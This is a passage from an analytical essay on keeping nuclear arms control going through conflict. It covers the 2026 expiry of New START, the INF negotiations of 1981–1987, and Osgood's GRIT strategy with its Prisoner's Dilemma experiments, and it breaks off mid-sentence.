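In September 2025, Putin proposed a partial separation of arms control from other conflicts, offering to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. He asked for nothing on Ukraine in return. President Donald Trump called it a good idea at first, but by January 2026 he was comfortable letting the treaty lapse, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said Washington never officially replied.

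This time the obstacle was China, which had about 600 warheads against roughly 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refused to take part. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on the eve of the expiry that real arms control was impossible without China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that extending the limits would not have helped the United States even if the law had allowed it. Russia countered that a wider treaty would have to include Britain and France.

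Here Washington linked the talks to another item on the agenda, China's growing arsenal, and that linkage did more than the fighting in Ukraine to prevent even a voluntary extension. The American worry about China's arsenal is real. But Perkovich had written earlier that when American governments urge China to join, they propose terms they know Beijing will not accept, and that the effort helps to win money for new weapons at home. Nobody can prove that this was the motive in 2026. In effect, Washington gave up a limit on one rival's arsenal because it could not get a limit on the other's.

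New START expired on 5 February 2026. This ended a system under which the two sides told each other whenever they moved a nuclear weapon, and they had exchanged more than 25,000 such notices under the treaty, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

### Did an informal understanding survive?

On the day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi were close to agreeing to keep observing its terms, possibly for another six months. The sources disagreed on how far the talks had got, and *US and Russia finalising deal to extend New START nuclear arms treaty* (Kalia, Shalal and Landay, 2026) reports that one said there was no agreement. *Američania a Rusi sa blížia k dohode*, in the Slovak newspaper Pravda, adds that both presidents still had to approve the plan. Trump posted the same day that American experts should work on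 a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty rather than extend New START.

The envoys were in Abu Dhabi for talks on ending the war in Ukraine. The meeting also produced an agreement to reopen a high-level line between the two militaries that had been closed since 2021. In this case the war gave the two governments a reason to meet, which helped arms control a little.

An understanding of this kind would have been hard to break because it would have bound the two sides to so little. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that it had no verification and no agreed definitions. The United States could load more warheads onto a submarine in port, or reopen launch tubes it had disabled under the treaty, without Russia knowing, and Russia could do much the same.

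By the summer, Russian officials were talking as if there had never been a deal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the Americans had declined to work on voluntary limits and seemed to be choosing an arms race (NEWS.ru, *Рябков раскрыл, как США разрушили СНВ-3*). Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that Washington had said it was ready to use its spare capacity, meaning to put stored warheads back on missiles (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). Kommersant reported that six months after the treaty expired, Moscow still said it would stay within the limits if the United States did, and that the American arms control advocate Daryl Kimball knew of no American breach. In October the same paper wrote that the two countries had neither a treaty nor a tacit arrangement, and were not in talks on one.

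Most likely, the envoys sketched an arrangement and the presidents never adopted it. Both sides may still have stayed near the old ceilings, since adding warheads to a whole force takes time. After 1979, by contrast, Carter, Reagan and Brezhnev each said publicly that he would hold back if the other side did. They also had a complete text, with definitions and counting rules, and each side could use satellites to observe most of what the text limited. New START's text was just as good, but its most important ceiling was on warheads, and satellites cannot show how many a missile carries.

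### Taiwan and the Chinese talks

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 to discuss nuclear arms control, for the first time in almost five years. They held no second round, and in July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was suspending the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

China gave up little by suspending the talks. It had never wanted limits while its arsenal was so much smaller, and the Americans were the ones asking for information. Stopping let China both punish Washington over Taiwan and avoid an unwelcome subject, so it is difficult to know how much Taiwan had to do with the decision. The same foreign ministry was still willing to extend a smaller courtesy two months later, in September 2024, when China gave the United States and others advance notice of a missile test into the Pacific. China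 did so again before another test in 2026, as *From declaration to feasibility*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, notes.

China and the United States resumed contact in 2026, though the Taiwan dispute was no nearer to a settlement. Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes quiet meetings about China's growing arsenal and about an American charge that China set off a very small nuclear explosion in June 2020. CNN reported that the two countries had discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making the proposal. Discretion had let the talks restart while the dispute was unresolved, but the Americans made them less discreet in October, when an official repeated the testing charge in public at a United Nations event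 that several diplomats found confrontational.

### What the presidents promised at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met on 19 November 2026, while wars were under way in Ukraine and Iran. They discussed both wars, but their joint declaration mentions neither. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court, which has a warrant out for Putin. The nuclear point comes last and is two sentences long.

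In the first sentence, the presidents repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on those words in 1985, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed them in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. In the second sentence, the presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, complained that this was weaker than the 2022 statement, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he also noted that the five powers have had their own nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

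The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American advocacy group, argued in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders, with clear orders to their experts to begin talks, would be a significant result. The presidents made the commitment but published no orders and named no negotiators. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did say the three countries would stay in touch at working level. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

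China had always rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals, but it has now agreed to a three-way dialogue on risk. Xi also suggested mechanisms for communicating in a crisis, according to an analysis in Responsible Statecraft, but the declaration does not include them. In his own remarks, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, the Arms Control Association noted, though that may mean little. The same morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his.

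### Routines that kept going

Two less ambitious arrangements have a much better record of surviving wars. One is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which came out of the Moscow summit. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns at the other side's ships, dazzled their bridges with searchlights or steered across their bows. Several ships collided. Naval officers from the two countries finished drafting the agreement in Washington in mid-May 1972, days after the mining of Haiphong, and their governments signed it in Moscow on 25 May.

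The agreement forbids simulated attacks and requires ships to keep clear of one another and signal what they are about to do. It does not limit where ships may go or how many a navy may have. It also requires the two navies to meet every year to review incidents since the last meeting. The usual figures are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the early 1980s. These are rough, since officers had to judge what was serious, but the improvement lasted into years when relations were terrible and both fleets were growing.

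The American and Soviet navies held their meetings in 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1984, when the Soviets had broken off the missile talks. But in 1985, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cut back the social events planned for the Soviet admirals, and Moscow called off the visit. The navies later resumed their meetings.

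India and Pakistan have an even simpler routine. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every 1 January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those facilities. The lists may be incomplete, and neither country lets the other check. But the exchange went ahead after the fighting at Kargil in 1999 and in January 2002, when the two armies were massing on the border. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, and they still exchanged lists on 1 January 2026, for the 35th year running.

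None of these arrangements limits weapons or admits inspectors, so a government gives up nothing by continuing them. They also become more useful in a crisis, because ships are more likely to collide, and missiles are more likely to hit a reactor, when the two sides are close to fighting. By contrast, a government that expects war is less willing to accept limits on its arsenal, because it wants more weapons and fewer inspectors.

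Scheduled talks also continue unless someone decides to stop them. The date is fixed or the meeting is annual, and junior officials or naval officers do the work, so no leader has to ask an enemy for a meeting and risk looking eager. Jacobson and Stein similarly observed that Eisenhower's moratorium on nuclear tests continued until somebody chose to end it.

Finally, stopping the exchange of nuclear lists would give neither India nor Pakistan much leverage, because it would endanger both about equally. By contrast, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers the two countries share, gave India a way to put pressure on Pakistan. The treaty had lasted through several wars, but India suspended it in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. This hurt Pakistan, which depends on those rivers. Pakistan threatened in turn to suspend all its agreements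 with India, yet the two countries exchanged nuclear lists as usual eight months later.

The 1998 maritime safety talks between the American and Chinese militaries have the same modest form as the Incidents at Sea meetings, but Beijing has cancelled them more than once. The two sides' interests are less evenly matched than they were in 1972, when the Soviet navy sailed the same oceans as the American navy and ran the same risks. American ships patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese ships seldom patrol close to America's, so Beijing can see rules that make these encounters safer as a favour to the Americans.

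The surviving pieces of US–Russian arms control fit this pattern. The two countries still give each other advance notice of missile launches through their risk reduction centres. Ryabkov said in 2026 that the emergency channels still worked and that Russia meant to keep what remained of the old system. In 2023 Putin refused to let New START's inspectors return and stopped the data exchanges. The Americans valued the inspections and the data more than he did.

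## Returning after a walkout: the missile talks of 1981–1987

Arms talks can also collapse over the weapons under negotiation. On 23 November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles because the United States had begun delivering new ones to Western Europe. Both sides returned to Geneva within sixteen months. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on terms that the Soviet ambassador had called impossible in 1981.

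### The missiles and the opening offers

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a truck-borne missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 km. It could reach every capital in Western Europe but not the United States. European governments worried that Moscow might doubt whether an American president would risk American cities to defend theirs. The decision to deploy it seems to have been less strategic than they assumed. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites a Communist Party official, Vitaly Kataev, who said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from the missile factories.

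In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles starting in 1983 and to negotiate with Moscow in the meantime. The plan included 464 cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that take hours to reach a distant target, and 108 Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles bound for West Germany. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned in Bonn in early 1983 that the Pershing IIs could hit targets deep in the Soviet Union "in a few minutes", according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*. American specialists thought the Pershing II lacked the range and accuracy for a surprise strike on the Soviet leadership, but the Soviets never believed them.

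The talks opened on 30 November 1981. Twelve days earlier, Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their SS-20s and two older types. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) later compared this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds" and called the early sessions time-fillers. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had told the National Security Council that the Soviets would "certainly reject" the proposal and that the United States would look good either way, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of Wilson's biography of the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that some officials later said the administration had proposed the zero option to make the talks fail, so that the deployment could go ahead.

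The Soviets proposed a limit of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted in the American total. This would have kept all the new American missiles out of Europe. Dobrynin told Nitze there was no chance Moscow would agree to Reagan's proposal, and Nitze replied that he thought the same about Washington and Brezhnev's proposal.

### The package of July 1982

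Nitze expected Soviet propaganda to wear down the European governments that had agreed to host the missiles. In July 1982 he arranged to meet his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, in the mountains near Geneva. During a walk there, Nitze showed him four papers that nobody in Washington had cleared. The fourth listed fifteen elements of a possible deal.

Each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe. A Soviet launcher carried one SS-20 with three warheads, and an American launcher carried four cruise missiles, which were slower and had one warhead each. The Soviets would therefore have had 225 warheads and the Americans 300. The Soviets had about 200 SS-20s west of the Urals and would have had to give up most of them, as well as freeze the number in Asia at 90. The United States would have given up the Pershing II.

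In Washington, Richard Boverie, the National Security Council's arms control director, complained that Nitze had "strayed way off the reservation". He worried that the allies and the press would accuse the administration of demanding zero in public while bargaining for something else in private. The Pentagon did not want to give up the Pershing II, and Reagan could not see why the United States should scrap its fast missiles while the Soviets kept theirs.

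Moscow also refused. Edward Rowny, who led the American team in the parallel talks on strategic weapons, wrote that the Soviets turned the package down before Washington did (Rowny, *Engineer Memoirs*). Their reasons are less well documented, but they probably did not want to approve 300 American missiles in Europe when European voters might stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF*, an American government paper (Reagan Library, 1983), judged that Moscow wanted to prevent the deployment entirely, not to shrink or delay it. The Soviet position in the talks supported this judgment. In March 1983 Reagan offered to settle for any equal number of warheads, and his negotiators suggested levels between 50 and 450, but the Soviets would not accept a single American missile.

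Rowny was relieved that Nitze's package failed, because he thought the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty after giving up the Pershing II. The 1987 treaty removed far more missiles than the package would have. But Rowny was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1982 could have counted on a Soviet leader like Gorbachev. If both capitals had accepted the package, they would have cut the SS-20 force five years earlier and might have avoided the walkout.

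### The walkout and the war scare

On 13 November 1983, with the first American missiles about to arrive, Kvitsinsky met Nitze in Geneva's botanic garden. He said his government would accept an American proposal to cut 572 warheads on each side, which would have reduced the American deployment to zero, and would set aside its demand about British and French forces for the time being. Nitze passed this on, and three days later Washington told him to refuse. The next day, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, Soviet ambassadors in five NATO capitals presented the idea as Nitze's own and left out the Soviet concession. The story was believable because Nitze had negotiated on his own the year before. According to Wilson, Nitze lost all respect for Kvitsinsky.

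The West German parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviets walked out the next day. In December the strategic talks broke up too, with no date set for resuming them. Moscow moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast.

Earlier that November, NATO staffs had rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviets put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. A 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the danger may have been serious, but the historian Simon Miles, who used Soviet-bloc archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had not feared an imminent attack. Reagan had begun to think that they might fear one. He wrote in his diary on 18 November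 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody had any such intention.

### Finding a way back

In a conciliatory speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan said that the two countries shared an interest in avoiding war and that he would meet the Soviets halfway if they negotiated in good faith. Secretary of State George Shultz had been pressing for more contact since early 1983, so the war scare may not explain the speech. Reagan did not offer new terms. The day after the speech, he and Nitze agreed that a new proposal would amount to "rewarding them for walking out".

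Moscow had said it would not return while the American missiles stayed, and Reagan would not remove them or make concessions to bring it back. The two sides resolved this by changing the subject of the talks. In June 1984 the Soviets proposed talks on preventing the "militarization of outer space". Their target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme Reagan had announced the year before. Shultz's State Department pointed out that ballistic missiles also pass through space, and Washington accepted the invitation on the understanding that it would raise missiles as well. Moscow called this a precondition, and the meeting never took place. But both governments had now publicly said they were willing to talk about something. Two weeks after Reagan's re-election in November, they agreed to negotiate on the whole range of nuclear and space weapons.

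Shultz and Gromyko agreed on the format of the talks in Geneva on 7 and 8 January 1985. Each country would send one delegation divided into three groups, for strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. The Soviets got space weapons on the agenda and could call the negotiations new, so they did not have to admit that they had returned to the old ones. The Americans got their missile talks back without withdrawing any of the 102 missiles in place by then. Gromyko asked for a halt to further deployment but did not insist on removing the missiles already deployed.

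The two sides did not settle whether an agreement in one group would have to wait for the other two. They said in their joint statement that all the questions would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) describes three negotiations that were to run "in parallel but separately". The vague wording helped both governments return to the talks, but it left the Soviets free to hold up agreement on one subject for the sake of another.

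The walkout had gained Moscow very little. The Americans kept deploying on schedule, and the Soviets started more than ten new SS-20 bases in the year they were away from the talks, the most in any year since 1977. When the talks resumed on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became leader, both sides picked up where they had left off.

### How the package blocked a deal at Reykjavik

The Soviet position began to change that October, when Gorbachev said an agreement on intermediate-range missiles need not wait for the other subjects. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first stage, the two superpowers would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. For the first time, the Soviets did not ask to keep some to balance the British and French forces.

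The Soviet General Staff, under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, drafted the plan. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly reject it. They expected it to score propaganda points, and if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would keep its larger conventional army while the Pershing IIs were eliminated. Weinberger had reasoned similarly about the zero option. Both leaders nevertheless took the other side's proposal seriously. Many American officials wanted to dismiss Gorbachev's plan as a stunt, but Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

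When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, they agreed in principle to limit each side to 100 intermediate-range warheads, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union would have cut its SS-20s from roughly 400 to 33, all in Asia. But Gorbachev would accept the limit only if missile-defence research was confined to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the nearly complete agreement failed along with the other proposals at the summit.

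The Americans saw the condition as a way to put public pressure on SDI, and it probably was, but it also had a purpose inside the Soviet government. Akhromeyev, speaking for the defence ministry, had agreed to the missile terms only as part of a package that limited American defences. Gorbachev could not drop the link without making what his generals would see as a one-sided concession. Linkage can work like this on any side of a negotiation, because officials will accept a concession they dislike in return for one from the other side.

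### Untying the package

By early 1987 several people were telling Gorbachev to break up the package. A group of former American officials, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow in the first week of February and told Akhromeyev that the package made progress impossible. Andrei Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, said much the same at a conference there. Soviet scientists had also persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, which made it easier for him to stop treating the program as the main danger.

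Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev made the strongest written case on 25 February. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that, somewhat surprisingly, Yakovlev hardly mentioned Soviet security. He argued that Reagan was weak after the Iran–Contra scandal, in which his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran, and that the right was strong in his administration. If Gorbachev wanted any agreement before Reagan left office in January 1989, he had to make a large offer soon. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev wanted some good news to offset the damage in Europe. The Politburo agreed the next day, on a motion from Gromyko, and Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. By the American agency's count, this was at least the fourth time in two years that the Soviets had joined or separated the subjects.

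The United States presented a draft treaty on 4 March. From then on the negotiators could negotiate over the missiles themselves, and they had three difficult problems to settle.

- Shorter-range missiles, which could fly 500 to 1,000 km, would have let the Soviets cover many of the same targets. The Americans had none deployed and wanted the right to match the Soviet number. Gorbachev told Shultz in April that he would rather destroy his. Shultz had no instructions to accept, and NATO took until June to agree.
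- West Germany owned older Pershing IA missiles that carried American warheads. Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's weapons. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the American and Soviet missiles were gone, which solved the problem while keeping the German-owned missiles out of the treaty.
- The Soviets wanted to keep 100 warheads in Asia. In July Gorbachev gave these up as well, which also made the treaty easier to check, since any missile of the banned type would now be a violation.

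Giving up the Oka, a new missile that NATO called the SS-23, did Gorbachev more political damage at home than any other concession. The Soviets had tested it only to 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. Shultz insisted on including it, and Gorbachev agreed in April while Akhromeyev was out of the room. Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, called the decision a "state crime". In late May a West German teenager landed a light aircraft next to Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. But according to a Soviet document from that October, a modified Oka could fly up to 600 km, which put it within the treaty's range. The document's drafters advised against telling the Americans.

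The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The difference in warheads was even larger, because each SS-20 carried three warheads. The American total included 169 shorter-range missiles, all of them old Pershing IAs in storage.

Because Gorbachev had agreed to give up the missiles in a separate treaty, he had less to bargain with over strategic weapons. He wanted a treaty halving those weapons while Reagan was still president, and thought the smaller agreement would lead to it. He pressed Shultz for an outline of the larger treaty in October 1987 but did not get one, and START I was not ready until July 1991.

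### Why the Soviets accepted

The most likely explanation is that the American deployment gave Moscow a reason to trade and that Gorbachev was willing to concede much more than his predecessors. Participants and historians disagree about how much each factor mattered.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credited American persistence and NATO's unity. It was writing for the Senate committee considering the treaty, so it had reason to praise the policy. Still, Soviet evidence supports part of the claim. While preparing for one summit, Gorbachev called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". His supporters in the military accepted unequal cuts because the American missiles could reach Soviet targets so quickly. ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) also lists fear of the Pershing II among the causes, along with NATO's unity and Gorbachev's rise. Without the deployment,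 the United States would have had little to destroy in exchange for the Soviet cuts.

Pressure poorly explains when the Soviets agreed to a deal and how much they conceded. They responded to the first American missiles by leaving the talks and building more of their own. In mid-1985 they were still demanding that all the American missiles be removed while a large SS-20 force stayed. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence had the opposite effect to the one Washington intended. A Soviet leader who only wanted the Pershing II removed could have held out for better terms, or at least kept the Oka.

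Savranskaya and Blanton attribute the Soviet concessions to what Gorbachev and his allies called "new thinking". Gorbachev and his allies wanted to ease the arms race's burden on the economy, and they saw the treaty as a first step towards a world without nuclear weapons and a partnership with the United States. If so, it mattered less to them which side destroyed more missiles. This is the best explanation of why the Soviets accepted unequal cuts and far-reaching inspections.

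New thinking is a weaker explanation for how the talks restarted. Gromyko, who was not a new thinker, agreed to the three negotiating groups two months before Gorbachev took power. Some of the ideas also predated Gorbachev. General Staff studies of 1968 and 1972 had already found that an army could not advance across a nuclear battlefield, though planners could not say so openly because of party doctrine. Even the decision to untie the package, which seems the clearest case of new thinking, rested on Yakovlev's calculation about the American political calendar.

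Many of the participants emphasize trust. For *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, Asinovskiy, Iliopoulou and colleagues interviewed Russian experts who remembered the Reagan–Gorbachev years as the best period in relations. The paper describes Reykjavik as the meeting that built the trust behind the treaty. The two leaders did learn from meeting each other. Gorbachev approved the abolition plan after discovering at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, that Reagan really wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons.

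The records from 1987 show much less warmth than the interviews, which date from more than thirty years later. After seeing Shultz in April, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty" and that the Americans were interested only in extracting concessions. In October he complained to Shultz that Washington was trying to squeeze as much as possible out of the Soviet Union. He had also untied the package without meeting Reagan again. Contact between leaders may matter more because only they can overrule their own officials than because it creates warmth. James Timbie, an arms control adviser at the State Department, had made this point in a 1984 paper, writing that American and Soviet leaders had directly worked out the basic terms of every significant agreement. In September 1987 Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear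 warheads.

Vaynman argues that doubt on both sides probably made the treaty possible, which is almost the reverse of the trust explanation. Her evidence for the American side is the meeting in the Miami hotel. For the Soviet side, she cites memos from late 1986 in which Gorbachev's advisers tried to work out what Iran–Contra and the Republican defeat in that year's congressional elections meant for Reagan. She concedes that precise accounts are scarce, and infers that Soviet leaders "must have wondered" whether the United States had become serious about restraint.

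Yakovlev's memorandum supports her claim that upheaval in Washington affected Soviet decisions, but he drew a different conclusion from it. He thought hardliners were in charge and the chance of a treaty was running out, and he did not suggest that a weakened Reagan might have become more cooperative. She also says little about why the Soviets gave up so many more missiles than the Americans.

The dates also pose a problem for Vaynman's argument. Three Soviet leaders died between November 1982 and March 1985, which should have made Moscow unusually hard to predict, yet the talks collapsed in the middle of this period. Vaynman could answer that Brezhnev's first two successors were elderly men from the same leadership and Gromyko still ran foreign policy, so Washington had little reason to revise its view of the Soviet Union until Gorbachev appointed a new foreign minister in July 1985.

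## One-sided steps that invite a reply

Gorbachev made his missile concessions in a negotiation, where neither side had to destroy anything until both had signed. A government can also act first, by stopping tests or scrapping some weapons on its own and inviting its rival to respond. This is much faster than negotiating a treaty, but the rival may benefit without doing anything in return.

### Osgood's procedure

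The American psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He saw that arms races already consist of one-sided steps, each of which provokes a larger one, and he wanted to run the process in reverse. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, later gave ten rules for it, which come down to this procedure:

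1. Keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to answer an attack, so that you can afford a step that goes unanswered.
2. Say publicly that you are trying to reduce tension, and announce each step before you take it.
3. Invite the other side to respond, but leave it to choose how.
4. Carry out the step on schedule, whatever the other side has promised, and in a form it can check.
5. If the other side responds, take a somewhat larger step. If it does not, keep taking steps of about the same risk, in different fields and places.

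Osgood thought that asking for a specific concession in return would sound like a demand backed by a threat. He also believed that a rival's own voluntary act of conciliation would do more to change its attitude than anything done to it. He thought a government should not mix threats with conciliatory steps, because each makes the other less believable. Bidgood, a specialist in US–Russian arms control, notes that Osgood's later rules put much more emphasis than his early ones on protecting a government whose rival takes advantage.

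In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Horowitz objected that the Cold War was a conflict of national interests, not of wills. If so, a rival may understand that a step is friendly and still have no reason to reciprocate. He also expected resistance at home from workers whose jobs depended on military production.

### The laboratory tests

Psychologists tested Osgood's ideas with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

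In *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981), 48 people played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some players received a note that amounted to "If you cooperate, I will". Others received an unconditional note in Osgood's style, which said that the opponent would cooperate because that was how both could score most. The rest got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

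Other experiments came a little closer to the situation of governments. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, used 32 groups as well as 32 individuals, and their GRIT player retaliated to some extent when exploited. In *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, by Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986), the simulated opponent began with hostile play, including threats, before turning conciliatory. Some evidence also supports starting small. Six studies by Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues let players decide how far to trust a partner separately from whether to cooperate. Average cooperation sometimes reached about 95%, higher than in comparable standard games.

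Lindskold's results are weak evidence about how states behave. The conciliatory opponent followed a script, so neither fear nor an election defeat could make it change course. The players risked only points, and they could find out within a few rounds whether a promise would be kept. They also knew the payoffs and saw every move correctly, which governments often do not.

### What one misread move does

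A player who follows "tit for tat" cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Suppose two such players are cooperating, and B mistakes one of A's moves for a defection. In the next round, B defects while A cooperates. In the round after that, each copies the other's last move, so A defects and B cooperates. From then on they take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

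Only another misreading can end the feud, and it is as likely to leave both players defecting as cooperating. Over a long game, the two spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves, so each averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points. The average is the same however rare the misreadings are.

The remedy is to forgive some apparent defections at random. Too much forgiveness invites exploitation, but the safe limit can be worked out. A player who slips in one defection gains 2 points, by getting 5 instead of 3. If the other forgives with probability *g*, the cheat faces retaliation in the next round with probability 1 − *g*, and loses 3 points by getting 0 instead of 3. Cheating therefore does not pay as long as

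3(1 − *g*) ≥ 2, or *g* ≤ 1/3,

assuming that the next round matters as much as this one. Defecting all the time does not pay either. It earns 5 points a third of the time and 1 point otherwise, an average of 2.33.

When both players forgive a third of apparent defections, a misreading leads to only two retaliations on average. The chance of six in a row is about 9%. If each player misreads one move in a hundred, each averages about 2.98 points.

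The one-third figure depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5.5 points instead of 5, the share of defections a player could safely forgive would fall to a sixth, and no government knows its rival's payoffs that precisely. A forgiving player also loses points against an opponent who always defects, averaging 0.67 a round instead of 1. Osgood's procedure limits this loss by keeping unanswered steps small.

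### Kennedy's speech of June 1963

On 10 June 1963, at American University in Washington, Kennedy gave the speech that Norman Cousins had urged him to give. He praised Soviet achievements, announced high-level talks in Moscow on a test ban, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, by Osgood's account, Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said he had ordered production of strategic bombers to stop. The hotline agreement followed on 20 June and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July. On 26 July, according to the U.S. State Department, Khrushchev told Harriman that Kennedy's speech was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt.

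Osgood considered these months the only real test of his strategy. He wrote that most steps by either side drew a roughly proportionate reply. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "the Kennedy experiment" and thought it stalled that autumn because it was working too well. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an Oregon magazine, quotes him as saying that the Soviets began offering steps of their own, which Washington had to answer or spoil the mood. West Germany was objecting more and more, and an election year was coming.

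Kennedy was probably not running an experiment. Harvard's Belfer Center says that he knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, but one of the two entries records only that a man in Ann Arbor had sent a copy. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no steps beyond the speech.

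The speech also gets credit for the hotline and the treaty, though the governments had been working on both before June. The two gestures required little sacrifice, since both countries had just finished a large round of atmospheric tests and the Soviet Union was relying more on missiles than on bombers. The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to defend a treaty he already had reasons to want, as his praise for the speech suggests.

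### The Soviet test halt, 1985–1987

Gorbachev tried a one-sided step in his first months in office. He told Reagan in a letter on 28 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. The halt would last longer if the United States stopped testing too. He announced the halt publicly the next day.

Gorbachev followed Osgood's rule of persisting even when the other side doesn't reply. He extended his halt to nuclear testing in January 1986, and in March he extended it again until the next American test. After that test, on 10 April, the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the halt was over, but Gorbachev extended it to August after the Chernobyl nuclear accident (The Christian Science Monitor, *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*). In August he extended it to the end of the year. He had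 also offered to admit American inspectors if the United States joined the halt, and Time reported that this offer made the administration start listening.

Reagan never joined Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing. By December 1986 the United States had carried out 24 tests during the halt, according to a Soviet statement in the Los Angeles Times (1986). American government analysts at FBIS (1986), which monitored foreign broadcasts, noticed in August 1986 that Gorbachev was making unusual efforts to justify the halt to the Soviet public. On 8 December, Zaykov, Sokolov and other senior Soviet officials (1986) proposed resuming tests after the first American test of 1987. The Soviet Union did so that February.

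Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, give several reasons for the American refusal:

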